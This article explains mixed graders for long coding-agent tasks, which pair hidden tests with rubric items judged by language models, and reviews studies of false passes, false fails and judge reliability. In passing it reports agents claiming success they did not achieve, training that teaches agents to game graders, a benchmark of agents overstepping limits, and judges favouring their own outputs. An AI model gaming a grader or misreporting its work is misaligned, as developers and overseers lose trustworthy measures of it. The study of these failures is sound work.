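# Combining executable tests with rubric items when grading long software-engineering tasks

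## What is a mixed grader, and why do long software tasks call for one?

A mixed grader is a program that scores software work by running tests on the code and by having a language model judge the work against a written list of criteria. The work comes from coding agents, which are language models that carry out a task by running commands, reading files and editing code over many steps. Developers need grades to measure how good an agent is and to train it. Agents now work on projects that would take a skilled engineer days or weeks, and they write code faster than people can review it, so machines do most of the grading.

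### One attempt, from request to grade

Pylint, a tool that looks for errors in Python code, includes a smaller program called pyreverse that draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints (notes in the code that state what kind of value a variable holds) and asked for the diagram to show the type, as in `a : String`. That complaint became a task in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems that companies long used to compare models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) uses the task as an example.

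An agent given this task starts with the text of the complaint and a copy of the codebase. It searches for the code that draws the diagrams, edits a file, runs pyreverse on a sample class, finds a wrong label and edits again. When it stops, it writes a closing message about what it did. One complete try is called an attempt, or a rollout in papers on training. The trajectory is the full record of the attempt, including its commands, outputs, edits and closing message. The patch is the final set of code changes.

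Most graders look only at the patch or the final state of the files. They have good reason to ignore the agent's closing message. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, found that failing agents often stop before time runs out and claim success, having run only checks based on their own idea of the right result.

An executable test is a program that runs the submitted code and returns pass or fail. A unit test checks one part of the system. For pyreverse, it might call the function that builds a label and check that the type appears in the result. An end-to-end test checks the whole system as a user would run it, for instance by running pyreverse on a file and comparing the finished diagram with the expected one. Either can be a hidden test, which the agent cannot see while it works. Each SWE-bench problem has hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed,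 plus regression tests that pass both before and after the fix and catch damage to other behavior. The patch has to pass all of them. The tests are hidden because an agent that could see every expected output could store the answers in a table instead of writing code to compute them.

A rubric item is one written criterion that the grader judges separately, usually as met or not met. For the pyreverse task, an item might read: "The patch extends the existing label code instead of adding a second copy of it." A test that only runs the program cannot check this, because both versions draw the same diagram. Instead, a model judge, which is a language model, reads the patch and decides whether it meets the item. An agentic judge can also run the code, inspect files or click through a finished application. *From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of model judges in software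 engineering, attributes their appeal to two problems with the alternatives. Expert review is slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, which often compare a text with a reference answer, miss qualities such as readability and usefulness.

Graders make two kinds of error. A false pass is a wrong or unacceptable solution that the grader accepts. If the tests for pyreverse tried only text variables, a patch that handled text but ignored numbers would pass. A false fail is an acceptable solution that the grader rejects. The actual hidden tests for pyreverse can cause this error because they import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that the original programmer chose and that appears nowhere in the complaint. A patch that draws perfect diagrams but gives the function another name fails before any check runs. (Many papers call these errors "false positives" and "false negatives".)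 Model judges also make both errors, for different reasons.

### From test suites to mixed graders

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) made grading by tests alone the standard. The benchmark has 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects. It gives a model each problem's description and the codebase, then runs the project's own tests on the model's patch. Claude 2, the best model tested in the paper, solved 1.96%. By February 2026 the top score on the Verified subset was 80.9%, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on that subset, partly because some tests rejected correct solutions and partly because models had seen the answers in training.

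Rubric grading of long agent work developed around a different task, replicating machine learning papers. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) had agents do this from scratch and used a model judge to mark the results against thousands of small criteria. Research on rubrics and research on tests for code converged in 2026. In January, *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) called verification a central bottleneck in training and evaluating coding agents, and reported rubric scores that agreed with tests while also flagging problems the tests missed. Scale AI, which sells evaluation data, and Cognition, which sells a coding agent, then released benchmarks with both kinds of check (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, *SWE Atlas*, 2026; Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Both companies gain if buyers think that tests are not enough,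 but others have moved in the same direction, including the group behind the Qwen models.

### Measuring agents and training them

Researchers measure agents by running each one on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, and reporting the share it solves. Customers and people concerned with safety both read these figures. OpenAI, for example, describes tracking coding ability as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities.

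The other use is reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, and the grader gives each attempt a number, called the reward. Training then makes the model's choices in high-reward attempts more likely and those in low-reward attempts less likely. The reward is the only information the training procedure uses about whether the work was good.

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes GRPO, a family of methods that compares attempts at the same task. In essence, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If one of eight attempts passes and earns 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.125. The passing attempt ends up at +0.875 and each failure at −0.125, so the model moves toward what the passing attempt did. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the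 model learns nothing from them. Researchers call a reward sparse when this is the usual outcome.

Grading errors also do different damage in benchmarks and in training. In a benchmark, a false fail lowers an agent's score, but the ranking stays the same if false fails affect all agents equally. They do not always do so. OpenAI found evidence that models which had seen a problem in training were more likely to pass its flawed tests, because they already knew the names and details that the description left out. In training, a wrong grade changes the model itself and so affects its later attempts. The Qwen Team (2026) point out in *The Verification Horizon* that a false pass reinforces incorrect behaviour and a false fail penalises correct behaviour.

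Training can also teach an agent to game the grader, which means raising the grade without doing the work that the grade is meant to measure. This can happen because training reinforces anything that raises the reward, whereas a single round of measurement does not. The Qwen Team regard every test and rubric as a stand-in for what the user wants, and they expect the gap between the two to grow as training continues. Gaming can still affect measurement, since agents may have learned it before anyone tests them.

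A grader can be good enough for one use and not for another. The Qwen Team describe a training method in which developers sample many attempts, keep those that score above a threshold, and train the model to imitate them. When there are plenty of attempts, rejecting some good ones does little harm, provided the grader rarely accepts bad ones. On a benchmark, however, every good solution the grader rejects makes the agent look worse than it is.

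Strict grading also causes more trouble in training than on a leaderboard. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI and the evaluator METR, agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code. The best attempts at one task passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed only on one rare case. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, so these attempts do not count, though Epoch AI explains in a footnote that it considers them near-perfect. That footnote is enough for someone reading a leaderboard, but a training run with the same rule would give those attempts zero reward, the same as an empty folder.

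### What length changes

The reference solutions in SWE-bench change 32.8 lines on average. Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate that each of the 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* would take an expert between 40 and 400 hours. One task is to rewrite Kubernetes, a large system for running server software, in another programming language. The average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Each task from Zeng and colleagues has 5 to 15 steps. The agent is allowed two to four hours per step and starts each one from the code it left in the step before.

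Longer tasks have more requirements, and each one makes an all-or-nothing rule harsher. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each step and the steps were independent, it would finish 43% of eight-step tasks and 21% of fifteen-step tasks. Real steps are not independent, because an early design mistake stays in the code and can spoil later steps. Zeng and colleagues found that the strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed every step in only 18.5% of its attempts, and 38 of the 69 tasks were not solved by any model. Desai and colleagues found no agent above 30%.

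Epoch AI reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a bioinformatics toolkit of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take an unaided engineer 2 to 17 weeks. This is the task with the one failed test. Another attempt on the same benchmark ran for 19 days and cost $2,600. When attempts are this expensive, a grade of just "fail" is a poor return because it does not distinguish an attempt that was nearly complete from one that went wrong in the first hour.

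Requests for longer tasks also leave more unspecified. A description of a 33-line fix can cover most of what matters, but a description of a whole application usually states what it should do and how other programs connect to it, and leaves the internal structure open. The Qwen Team adds that people often cannot state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. Some benchmark designers now omit details deliberately. The task descriptions of Lu and colleagues are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, and the agent has to infer the rest from the codebase and its guidelines, as a human contributor would.

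An open request allows several good designs, so hidden tests for it are hard to write. A test has to rely on fixed details, such as a function name or an output format. In a small fix, the surrounding code supplies most of these, though the `get_annotation` case shows how this can still go wrong. In a project built from nothing, the agent chooses the names and structure. The designers can fix more details in the request, but then it no longer resembles what a user would write. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that fully hidden tests may require over-specific instructions on long tasks. Most of their tasks therefore include some visible checks that the agent can use as it works, with stricter hidden ones for the final score.

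Another option is to test only the program's external behaviour. Epoch AI compares the printed output of the rebuilt program with that of the original, character for character, on hundreds to thousands of cases, and hides about a third of them. Zeng and colleagues likewise check commands, network protocols and file formats, often with existing official test suites. Both benchmarks contain very long tasks and neither relies on a rubric, so length alone does not make a mixed grader necessary. Tests can determine nearly the whole grade when an existing program or a published standard defines the right behaviour.

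Many projects have no such reference. The tasks of Desai and colleagues include clones of well-known products, such as a Slack-style chat application. Tests can check that a message arrives, but they are much less suited to judging whether a person could find the button that sends it. For four of the 20 tasks, the researchers therefore added an agentic judge that operates the application on screen and assesses its interface. The final score is the lower of the test score and the judge's score.

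The Qwen Team also argues that tests can fall short even for judging correctness. A large project may need hundreds of tests, more than people can write by hand for every training task, and a fixed suite cannot anticipate the unusual cases that each new design brings. The team uses an agentic judge that draws up a checklist from the request and examines the finished code against it. Human experts could do the same job, but not at this scale. Starace and colleagues found that grading one attempt to replicate a paper could take an expert tens of hours.

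## When do executable tests give the wrong verdict?

A test suite costs far less than having an expert grade the work, because once written, it can grade any number of attempts. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 explains that benchmarks rely on such suites because they are reusable, run quickly and require no manual review. The same patch normally gets the same verdict every time, and that verdict depends on what the code does when it runs.

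Passing a thorough test suite is strong evidence that code is correct. In one METR task, an agent had to write a function that cuts a section out of a string without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The project's 26 tests covered ten kinds of input, including empty strings, negative positions and emoji with skin tones. The agent's function passed them all, and METR judged it functionally identical to the human version.

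Many suites are less thorough and were written for another purpose. In SWE-bench and its successors, the tests come from the pull request (a set of changes submitted to a project for approval) that fixed the issue. The programmer wrote the tests to confirm that particular fix, but the benchmark uses them to grade any patch an agent might submit. One suite can therefore produce both false passes and false fails.

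### Patches that pass although the code is wrong

One SWE-bench task asks the agent to change how Django, a Python web framework, gives the database password to PostgreSQL's command-line client. The password must go in an environment variable, a named value that one program passes to another. The value has to be text, so the original fix converts the password to text first. The test uses only the password `secret`, which is already text. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 agent patches that leave out the conversion and still pass this test, but fail when a test supplies a number as the password.

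Yu and colleagues looked for gaps in the tests for all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for the lines of code that each fix affects, then plausible wrong patches that passed every existing test, and then more tests to catch those patches. The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The new suites rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.78%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

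Tests targeting previously unexecuted lines raised the number of tasks with at least one rejected patch only from 190 to 198, whereas tests built from wrong patches raised it to 251. A test can run a faulty line and still miss the fault if it doesn't use an input that exposes it. The researchers read 100 of the rejected patches and found that 47 had logic errors and another 35 handled the main case but missed an edge case.

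The 19.78% figure depends on the accuracy of the new tests, which were at first too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks. The researchers found those by hand and corrected them, but any they missed would make correct patches look wrong. Earlier work found far fewer false passes. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 169 in SWE-bench Verified after adding tests and correcting the parser that extracts results from the test output. Agents can exploit tests deliberately, but wrong patches can also pass unintentionally when the tests miss a case.

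### Patches that work but that a project would not accept

Maintainers decide what enters an open-source project, and they merge the pull requests they accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides every score by the human figure, so if maintainers would merge 34% of an agent's patches, the agent scores 50%.

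On this scale, agents scored an average of 24.2 percentage points lower when maintainers judged their patches than they did on the tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They also rejected almost a third of the human patches, so METR checked whether their strictness explained the gap. It counted a patch as good if a maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to acceptable, a threshold that about 85% of the human patches met. The agents' scores were still only about half of their test scores.

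The gap between test results and maintainers' judgments affects claims about how long a task an agent can handle. METR estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when success was judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when it was judged by maintainers. METR is confident that the maintainers' standard gives shorter task lengths, but found only weak evidence that agents improve more slowly by that standard.

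The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches did not properly fix the issue and some broke other code, and more tests might have caught both. Others had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. The mix of reasons varied by model. The maintainers accepted barely more patches from Claude 4 Opus than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many more of Claude 4 Opus's failures were due to code quality alone. GPT-5 was substantially weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

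These agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025 and could not revise their work after feedback, which human contributors usually can. METR stresses that the study does not reveal a fundamental limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The 24-point gap is therefore not an estimate for agents from late 2026. Their code may be much cleaner, but the benchmark's tests would not measure that improvement.

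In METR's August 2025 study, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects. The tasks had taken the human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the hidden tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks. Four of these had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or substandard documentation, three had formatting or typing faults, and two had other quality problems. One had a fault in its core function that the hidden tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch acceptable, about a third of the time the maintainers had spent on the whole task.

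The emoji function was one of the four. It gave the right answers, but the agent had written its own code to count characters even though the project already had a function for that. The agent had also added redundant input checks, and the documentation and tests were inadequate.

Attempts that failed the hidden tests had these quality problems about as often as attempts that passed. The test result was informative about the core function but about little else. Only four attempts passed, though, and both projects have stricter standards than much ordinary software.

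### Correct patches that fail

In another Django task, a form field for choosing a date crashes when somebody submits an enormous year. The request is that the field should not crash, with no return value specified. The hidden test accepts only the string `0-0-0`. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, point out that a fix could return the submitted values, as the field already does for other invalid dates. That fix would stop the crash but fail the test.

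Some tests check behavior that the task description doesn't mention. In SymPy, a mathematics library, one pull request fixed three problems in a single function. The SWE-bench Verified task made from it describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

OpenAI found this case in an audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults. In 35.5% the tests enforced particular implementation details, in 18.8% they checked functions that the request did not mention, and the remaining 5.1% had other faults. Because OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often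 failed, the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. The faulty tasks make up about 82 of the benchmark's 500, or 16%, not counting any faulty tasks among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) covers the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them based on the requests, the tests and earlier attempts by models. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents investigated each flagged task with access to its code, so that they could tell real gaps in the request from ambiguities that the surrounding code would settle. A researcher then made the final decision and counted 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming their own view before seeing the filter's analysis, and counted 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the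 tasks are broken and withdrew its February recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro.

In SWE-Bench Pro, overly strict tests, requests that omit requirements and misleading requests all cause false fails. Tests that cover too little of the requested feature cause false passes. The engineers found this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. The best models were scoring 80.3% at the time, so if about 30% of the tasks are broken, those models must have passed some of the broken ones. A model can easily pass a weak test, and it can pass an overly strict one by guessing the original programmer's choice or remembering it from training.

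OpenAI benefits if its models' failures turn out to be the benchmark's fault, but Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University arrived at similar figures by another method. They gave two language models each task's request and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They counted a task as too strict if both answers were no. This flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro. On tasks with known answers, taken partly from OpenAI's earlier screening, the method caught 89% of the overly strict tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

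Aggarwal and Hu also checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen the flagged tests in SWE-bench Verified, then reran 2,186 patches from leading agents that had failed the original tests, and 61% passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because loosening any test lets more through. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed too. If every newly passing patch on the flagged tasks were correct, the top 30 agents would each gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. Stricter tests by Yu and colleagues lowered scores on the same benchmark by an average of 14.56 points. Overly strict and overly loose tests thus cause errors of comparable size, but the errors affect different patches and do not cancel out for any particular agent, and correcting either kind changes nearly the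 whole ranking.

METR's maintainers found far fewer false fails. They looked at failed patches for 27 issues and found only one issue where the tests rejected a patch they would have merged. METR did not choose these patches at random. The maintainers also applied a different standard from someone auditing the tests. When the tests reject a patch that works but is badly written, a maintainer counts it as a correct rejection, while an auditor counts it as a false fail.

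### Removing faulty tasks from training

Training uses far more tasks than engineers can audit. *The Verification Horizon*, a paper by the Qwen Team, describes building tasks automatically from GitHub pull requests. Some of these tasks have faulty tests. One task's full request is "do-while loop", but its tests also require two operators unrelated to loops. In another, the expected output message contains a typo, so a patch that spells the message correctly fails.

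The team built an agentic judge to find such tasks. It decides whether the request is clear enough to act on and whether the tests match that request. The team compared the judge's decisions with human labels using precision and recall. For each category, precision is the share of tasks the judge put there that human annotators had also put there, and recall is the share of the annotators' tasks that the judge found.

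| Judge's setup (majority of three votes, Qwen-Max) | Clear request: precision / recall | Tests match request: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 95.50% / 92.21% | 73.47% / 76.60% |
| With worked examples | 100.00% / 85.71% | 78.72% / 78.72% |
| With worked examples and the original fix | 100.00% / 83.12% | 75.93% / 87.23% |

Deciding whether the tests match the request is harder, because the judge has to work out from the source code which behavior the tests cover, and the mismatch is often subtle. With the original fix, the judge found more of the relevant cases but was somewhat less precise. Even in the best setup, about a fifth to a quarter of its labels in this category differed from the annotators'.

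The Qwen Team then compared task quality with how often an internal model solved each task, and found a much larger share of faulty tasks among those the model never solved than among those it solved often. Aggarwal and Hu found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified. Their judges flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% had solved. A task that no agent solves may therefore be broken rather than especially hard. Training on a broken task either wastes attempts that all earn zero or rewards whichever attempt happens to match an arbitrary detail.

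A model the team trained only on tasks that had passed the filter did better on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro than one trained without the filter, and about equally well on SWE-bench Verified. This supports filtering, but the comparison involves one internal model, and SWE-Bench Pro has the faults that OpenAI found. A judge with these error rates will also reject some sound tasks, and the hard ones are difficult to replace.

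### Which faults better tests can repair

Scale AI, which created SWE-Bench Pro, repaired it with Reflection AI. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repair changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. It counts each task once, under its main fault.

| Fault | Usual effect | Tasks repaired | Tasks discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the request never states | False fail | 119 | 22 |
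| Request contradicts the tests | False fail | 10 | 5 |
| Tests leave part of the change unchecked | False pass | 1 | 33 |
| Request gives away part of the solution or the tests | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Grading setup can decide the result | Either | 228 | 19 |
| Other | | 15 | 6 |

The most common faults were in the grading setup and had little to do with what the tests check. Some test runs crashed after starting up to 128 parallel processes on a small file. Others ran out of memory because they tested a whole codebase when only one part mattered. Engineers can fix such problems without changing the request, but until the machine running the tests is set up properly, the verdicts aren't repeatable.

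A missing requirement can often be fixed by adding one sentence to the request. In a task from the security scanner vuls, two agents reported an application as `Sample.app`, which was a reasonable reading of the request, but the test expected `Sample`. The repaired request includes an instruction to remove the `.app` ending. To check such repairs, Dan and colleagues had a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, write a patch from the revised text. They kept the repair only if that patch passed the hidden tests. A passing patch proves that a fair reader of the request can pass the tests, although a different fair reader might still fail.

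Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks on the revised benchmark. Newer models and the removal of 89 tasks explain part of the rise over earlier scores, but a score this high would hardly be possible if many of the remaining tests rejected correct work.

The 33 tasks discarded for weak tests could have been repaired. The engineers had decided not to write new tests, but Yu and colleagues show that such tests can be written, even automatically. It is hard to make tests stricter without also rejecting good patches. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had 12 agent configurations write tests and ran them on a large pool of good and bad patches. The configuration that was best at detecting bad patches, with a score of 88.57%, accepted only 50.20% of the good ones. Loosening tests can let bad patches through. In Aggarwal and Hu's control experiment, most of the patches that got through came from five tasks.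 In four of those tasks, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one that the original test had rightly covered.

Careful selection can avoid much of this for small fixes. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark of bugs, requires that any reasonable fix pass the hidden tests, and forbids tests that depend on the exact wording of an error message unless the project has committed to that wording. A majority of the four human reviewers found that all 50 bugs in a sample met the requirement.

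Task selection works less well when the request leaves the design open, as requests for long projects often do. Dan and colleagues discarded tasks whose tests depended on how the original fix was written, because stating those details in the request would have given away the solution. When the design is open, a fixed test suite either fails good designs or requires a particular one, unless someone adapts the tests to each submission.

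Executable checks cover only part of code quality. Standard tools can check formatting and types and measure how much of the code an agent's own tests execute, which would catch several of the faults reported in METR's 2025 study. No comparable tool can check whether documentation explains the right things or whether the next programmer will be able to follow the code. The Qwen Team gives the example of two patches, one that repairs the cause of a bug and one that only suppresses the symptom. Both can pass the whole test suite, and an all-or-nothing reward treats them as equally good.

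## How reliable is a model's verdict on a rubric item?

A rubric item can cover what tests miss, but the grade then depends on a model's reading of the code. The grade can be wrong because the item is too vague to apply or demands something that a good solution doesn't need. The model can also give the wrong verdict on a sound item.

*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* includes an example of a bad item, which a model wrote for a Django task. It requires a patch to keep its changes between lines 1218 and 1230 of one file. Any careful judge can apply this item correctly, but doing so means marking down a good fix made elsewhere.

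Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, describe wrong verdicts on another Django task, which changes the default permissions for uploaded files. Four agents submitted patches that made the same effective change and nothing else. A model judge applied the same items to each patch and scored three of them at 0.76 out of 1 and the fourth at 0.24. A stronger judge might have avoided this inconsistency, but would not have solved the problem with the line numbers.

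### From "well designed" to an item that a judge can apply

The item "The code is well designed" leaves the judge to decide what good design means. One judge might look at function names and another at duplicated code, and each could defend either verdict. In METR's emoji task, the agent had duplicated the project's function for counting characters. A better item for that fault would be:

> The patch counts characters by calling the project's existing function and does not add a second one. Evidence: the lines the patch adds.

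The item now specifies what the judge should look for and where. Two people who read the same patch should reach the same verdict, and anyone who doubts it can check the lines. But the item covers only one fault, and each of the patch's other faults would need its own item, so rubrics get long. The refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, which ask an agent to restructure code without changing its behavior, have an average of 17.4 items each.

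A rubric item should specify the result but not how to achieve it. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, includes an example written for the paper. A user wants an app to confirm receipt of incoming messages even when it fails to process them, so that partner companies stop resending them. If the app does this without saving the messages, it can lose them permanently. The item requires the agent either to prevent the loss or to warn the user about it. A note to the grader includes the instruction "Judge the outcome, not the route" and lists three acceptable designs.

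Negative wording can also confuse a judge. The SWE Atlas judge instructions printed by Raghavendra and colleagues include the sample item "Does NOT introduce a new dependency on `unsafe` Rust code", for which the judge must answer yes if the patch does introduce one. A judge could read the patch correctly and still give the wrong verdict.

Expert review removes some bad rubric items. Three experts audited every SWE Atlas task, and Raghavendra and colleagues dropped any item that at least two of the experts considered invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive.

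### How often judges agree with people

Researchers measure how often a model judge is wrong by comparing its verdicts with human ones. People also disagree about rubric items, so the comparison needs to include how often people agree with each other.

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, built the benchmark RuVerBench to test how reliably models judge rubric items. Its coding part has 843 cases, each pairing one trajectory with one rubric item. The trajectories come from 210 tasks and average 49,400 tokens. Two groups of people independently labeled every case without seeing any model's verdict, and the researchers settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence. Eighteen models then judged the same cases, one item at a time.

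The agents had met 698 of the 843 items, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 83% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore use balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of met items that the judge marks as met and the share of unmet items that it marks as unmet. A judge that always answers "met" gets 100% on the first and 0% on the second, so its balanced accuracy is 50%.

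GPT-5.4 scored highest on the coding cases at 89.4%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 86.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 85.0%. Several small models scored between 70% and 75%. The two human groups scored 94.8% and 86.2% against the final labels. The best judge did about as well as a trained annotator, but the comparison favors the humans because the final labels came from their own answers.

Heiner and colleagues tested newer models as judges. Software engineers judged rubric items on attempts at 14 tasks. On five of those tasks, a second engineer judged the same items without seeing the first engineer's labels, and the two agreed on 85% of 293 verdicts. Gemini 4 Argon also agreed with the first engineer on 85% of them, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each agreed on 86%.

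These figures may be too high. Whenever all three models gave the same verdict, both engineers saw it before confirming or overturning it, which could have made them agree more often with the models and with each other. The sample is also small, with 95% confidence intervals that run from about 78% to 93%. Surge AI benefits if buyers trust model judges. GPT-6 Sol, the judge it uses for the public leaderboard, was not one of the three models compared, though Heiner and colleagues say a separate internal comparison found it on par with the best judges.

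The engineers also said which of two attempts at the same task they preferred. The second engineer and Gemini 4 Argon each matched the first engineer on 14 of 15 pairs, and Claude Fable 5.1 matched on 13. GPT-6 Astra matched on only 9, although it had done as well as any judge on single items. A few wrong verdicts on important items may reverse a comparison, but 15 pairs are too few to tell. The confidence interval for Astra's 9 of 15 runs from 32% to 84%.

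For SWE Atlas, Raghavendra and colleagues compared three model judges with human raters on 200 verdicts. Agreement with the humans, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro. They chose Opus 4.5 as the judge for the whole benchmark. All the responses in this check came from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, so both models were partly grading their own work.

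They also ran two checks without people. Three newer judges graded the same responses, and their pairwise kappa across 1,306 verdicts ranged from 0.74 to 0.84. Opus 4.5 then graded 30 answers five times each and gave the same verdict all five times on 99.2% of the 510 items. Such consistency makes a score repeatable but doesn't show that the verdicts are correct.

*SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark on designing software specifications, reports similar agreement. Two reviewers labeled 852 items and agreed on 89.6% of them, and a single model verdict agreed with a reviewer 89.9% of the time on average. On the 763 items where the reviewers agreed, the majority of nine model verdicts matched them 95.8% of the time. For each reviewer, roughly half or more of the majority's disagreements were on the 89 items where the two reviewers disagreed.

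These studies suggest that a good judge is about as reliable as a second engineer on clearly written items. Disagreements still occur on roughly one item in ten, or even one in seven. In sudo L7, missing one important item fails the whole attempt, so a single wrong verdict can decide the grade.

### Which items judges get wrong most

In RuVerBench, judges generally scored lowest on items about how the agent used its tools and whether it followed the rules of the system and the project. The median judge scored about 76% in each of these categories, compared with about 81% on items about the requested task or about planning. A judge has to check every step of the trajectory to decide whether an agent ever broke a rule, but it can often confirm that a function exists from the final code alone. The gap can be larger for a single model, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 86.0% on task items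 and 72.1% on tool items. GPT-5.4, the strongest judge, was instead weakest on task items.

*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their limits, found a similar difference. Three annotators labeled 200 cases. Model judges agreed strongly with them on file reading, damage to the environment and excessive use of resources. The judges did worse at determining whether the agent had followed its instructions, because that required tracking all its actions through a long log and working out their combined effect.

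Peng and colleagues examined the mistakes of leading judges and found two main types. In one, the judge accepts partial evidence as full success. In a simplified example, an agent has a hidden instruction never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that instruction. When a user asks for a key, the agent refuses but cites the instruction. The rubric item requires the agent not to reveal hidden instructions, yet the judge marks it as met because the agent refused to give the key.

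In the other type, the judge adds requirements that are not in the item, such as specific wording. GPT-5.4 often did this on coding trajectories by treating optional steps, or steps whose conditions never arose, as required. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more lenient and sometimes overlooked missing steps. An agent's grade can therefore depend on which judge the developers choose, even when the judges have similar overall scores.

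Judges that only read code can also miss that it doesn't run. In a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, one patch added the requested feature but put a malformed line into another function, so Python could not load the module. Gerek and colleagues' judge, which could not run anything, gave the patch a score of 0.943. They note that a simple syntax checker can detect this kind of error. An agentic judge could have found it by importing the module.

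None of these studies measures how judges handle truly vague items. Peng and colleagues removed about 6% of the items they collected because people could not label them reproducibly, along with items that called for subjective preference. Their scores therefore apply to clear items, and a judge would probably do worse on an item such as "The code is well designed".

Some mistakes come from how developers use the judge. Peng and colleagues tested six judges on a fifth of the benchmark and found that all of them scored lower on coding trajectories, often by more than ten points, when they judged four or five items in one call. Asking the same judge three to five times and taking the majority vote helped, but further votes added little, because they cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. Telling the judge to be strict raised one small model's score by 11.8 points and lowered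 that of the much stronger Kimi K2.6 by 9.2.

Votes from different models might correct more errors, since strong judges tend to make different mistakes. On average, only about a fifth of the coding errors overlapped between the three leading models. In *SLR-Eval*, however, the majority of nine verdicts agreed with each reviewer only about one percentage point more often than a single verdict did.

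### Judges that favor their own work or a confident comment

Judges also respond to things unrelated to the item, such as whether they wrote the response. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias on tasks, some of them in coding, where a program can determine the correct verdict on each item. When a response failed an item, some judges were more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the response was their own. Using several judges reduced the bias but did not remove it. The items were entirely objective, so precise wording does not prevent this error.

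A judge model's bias toward its company's other models matters most when those models are in the ranking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol grades the sudo L7 leaderboard, but three Claude models lead it, so a preference for OpenAI's models cannot explain who came first, though it could still affect the lower places.

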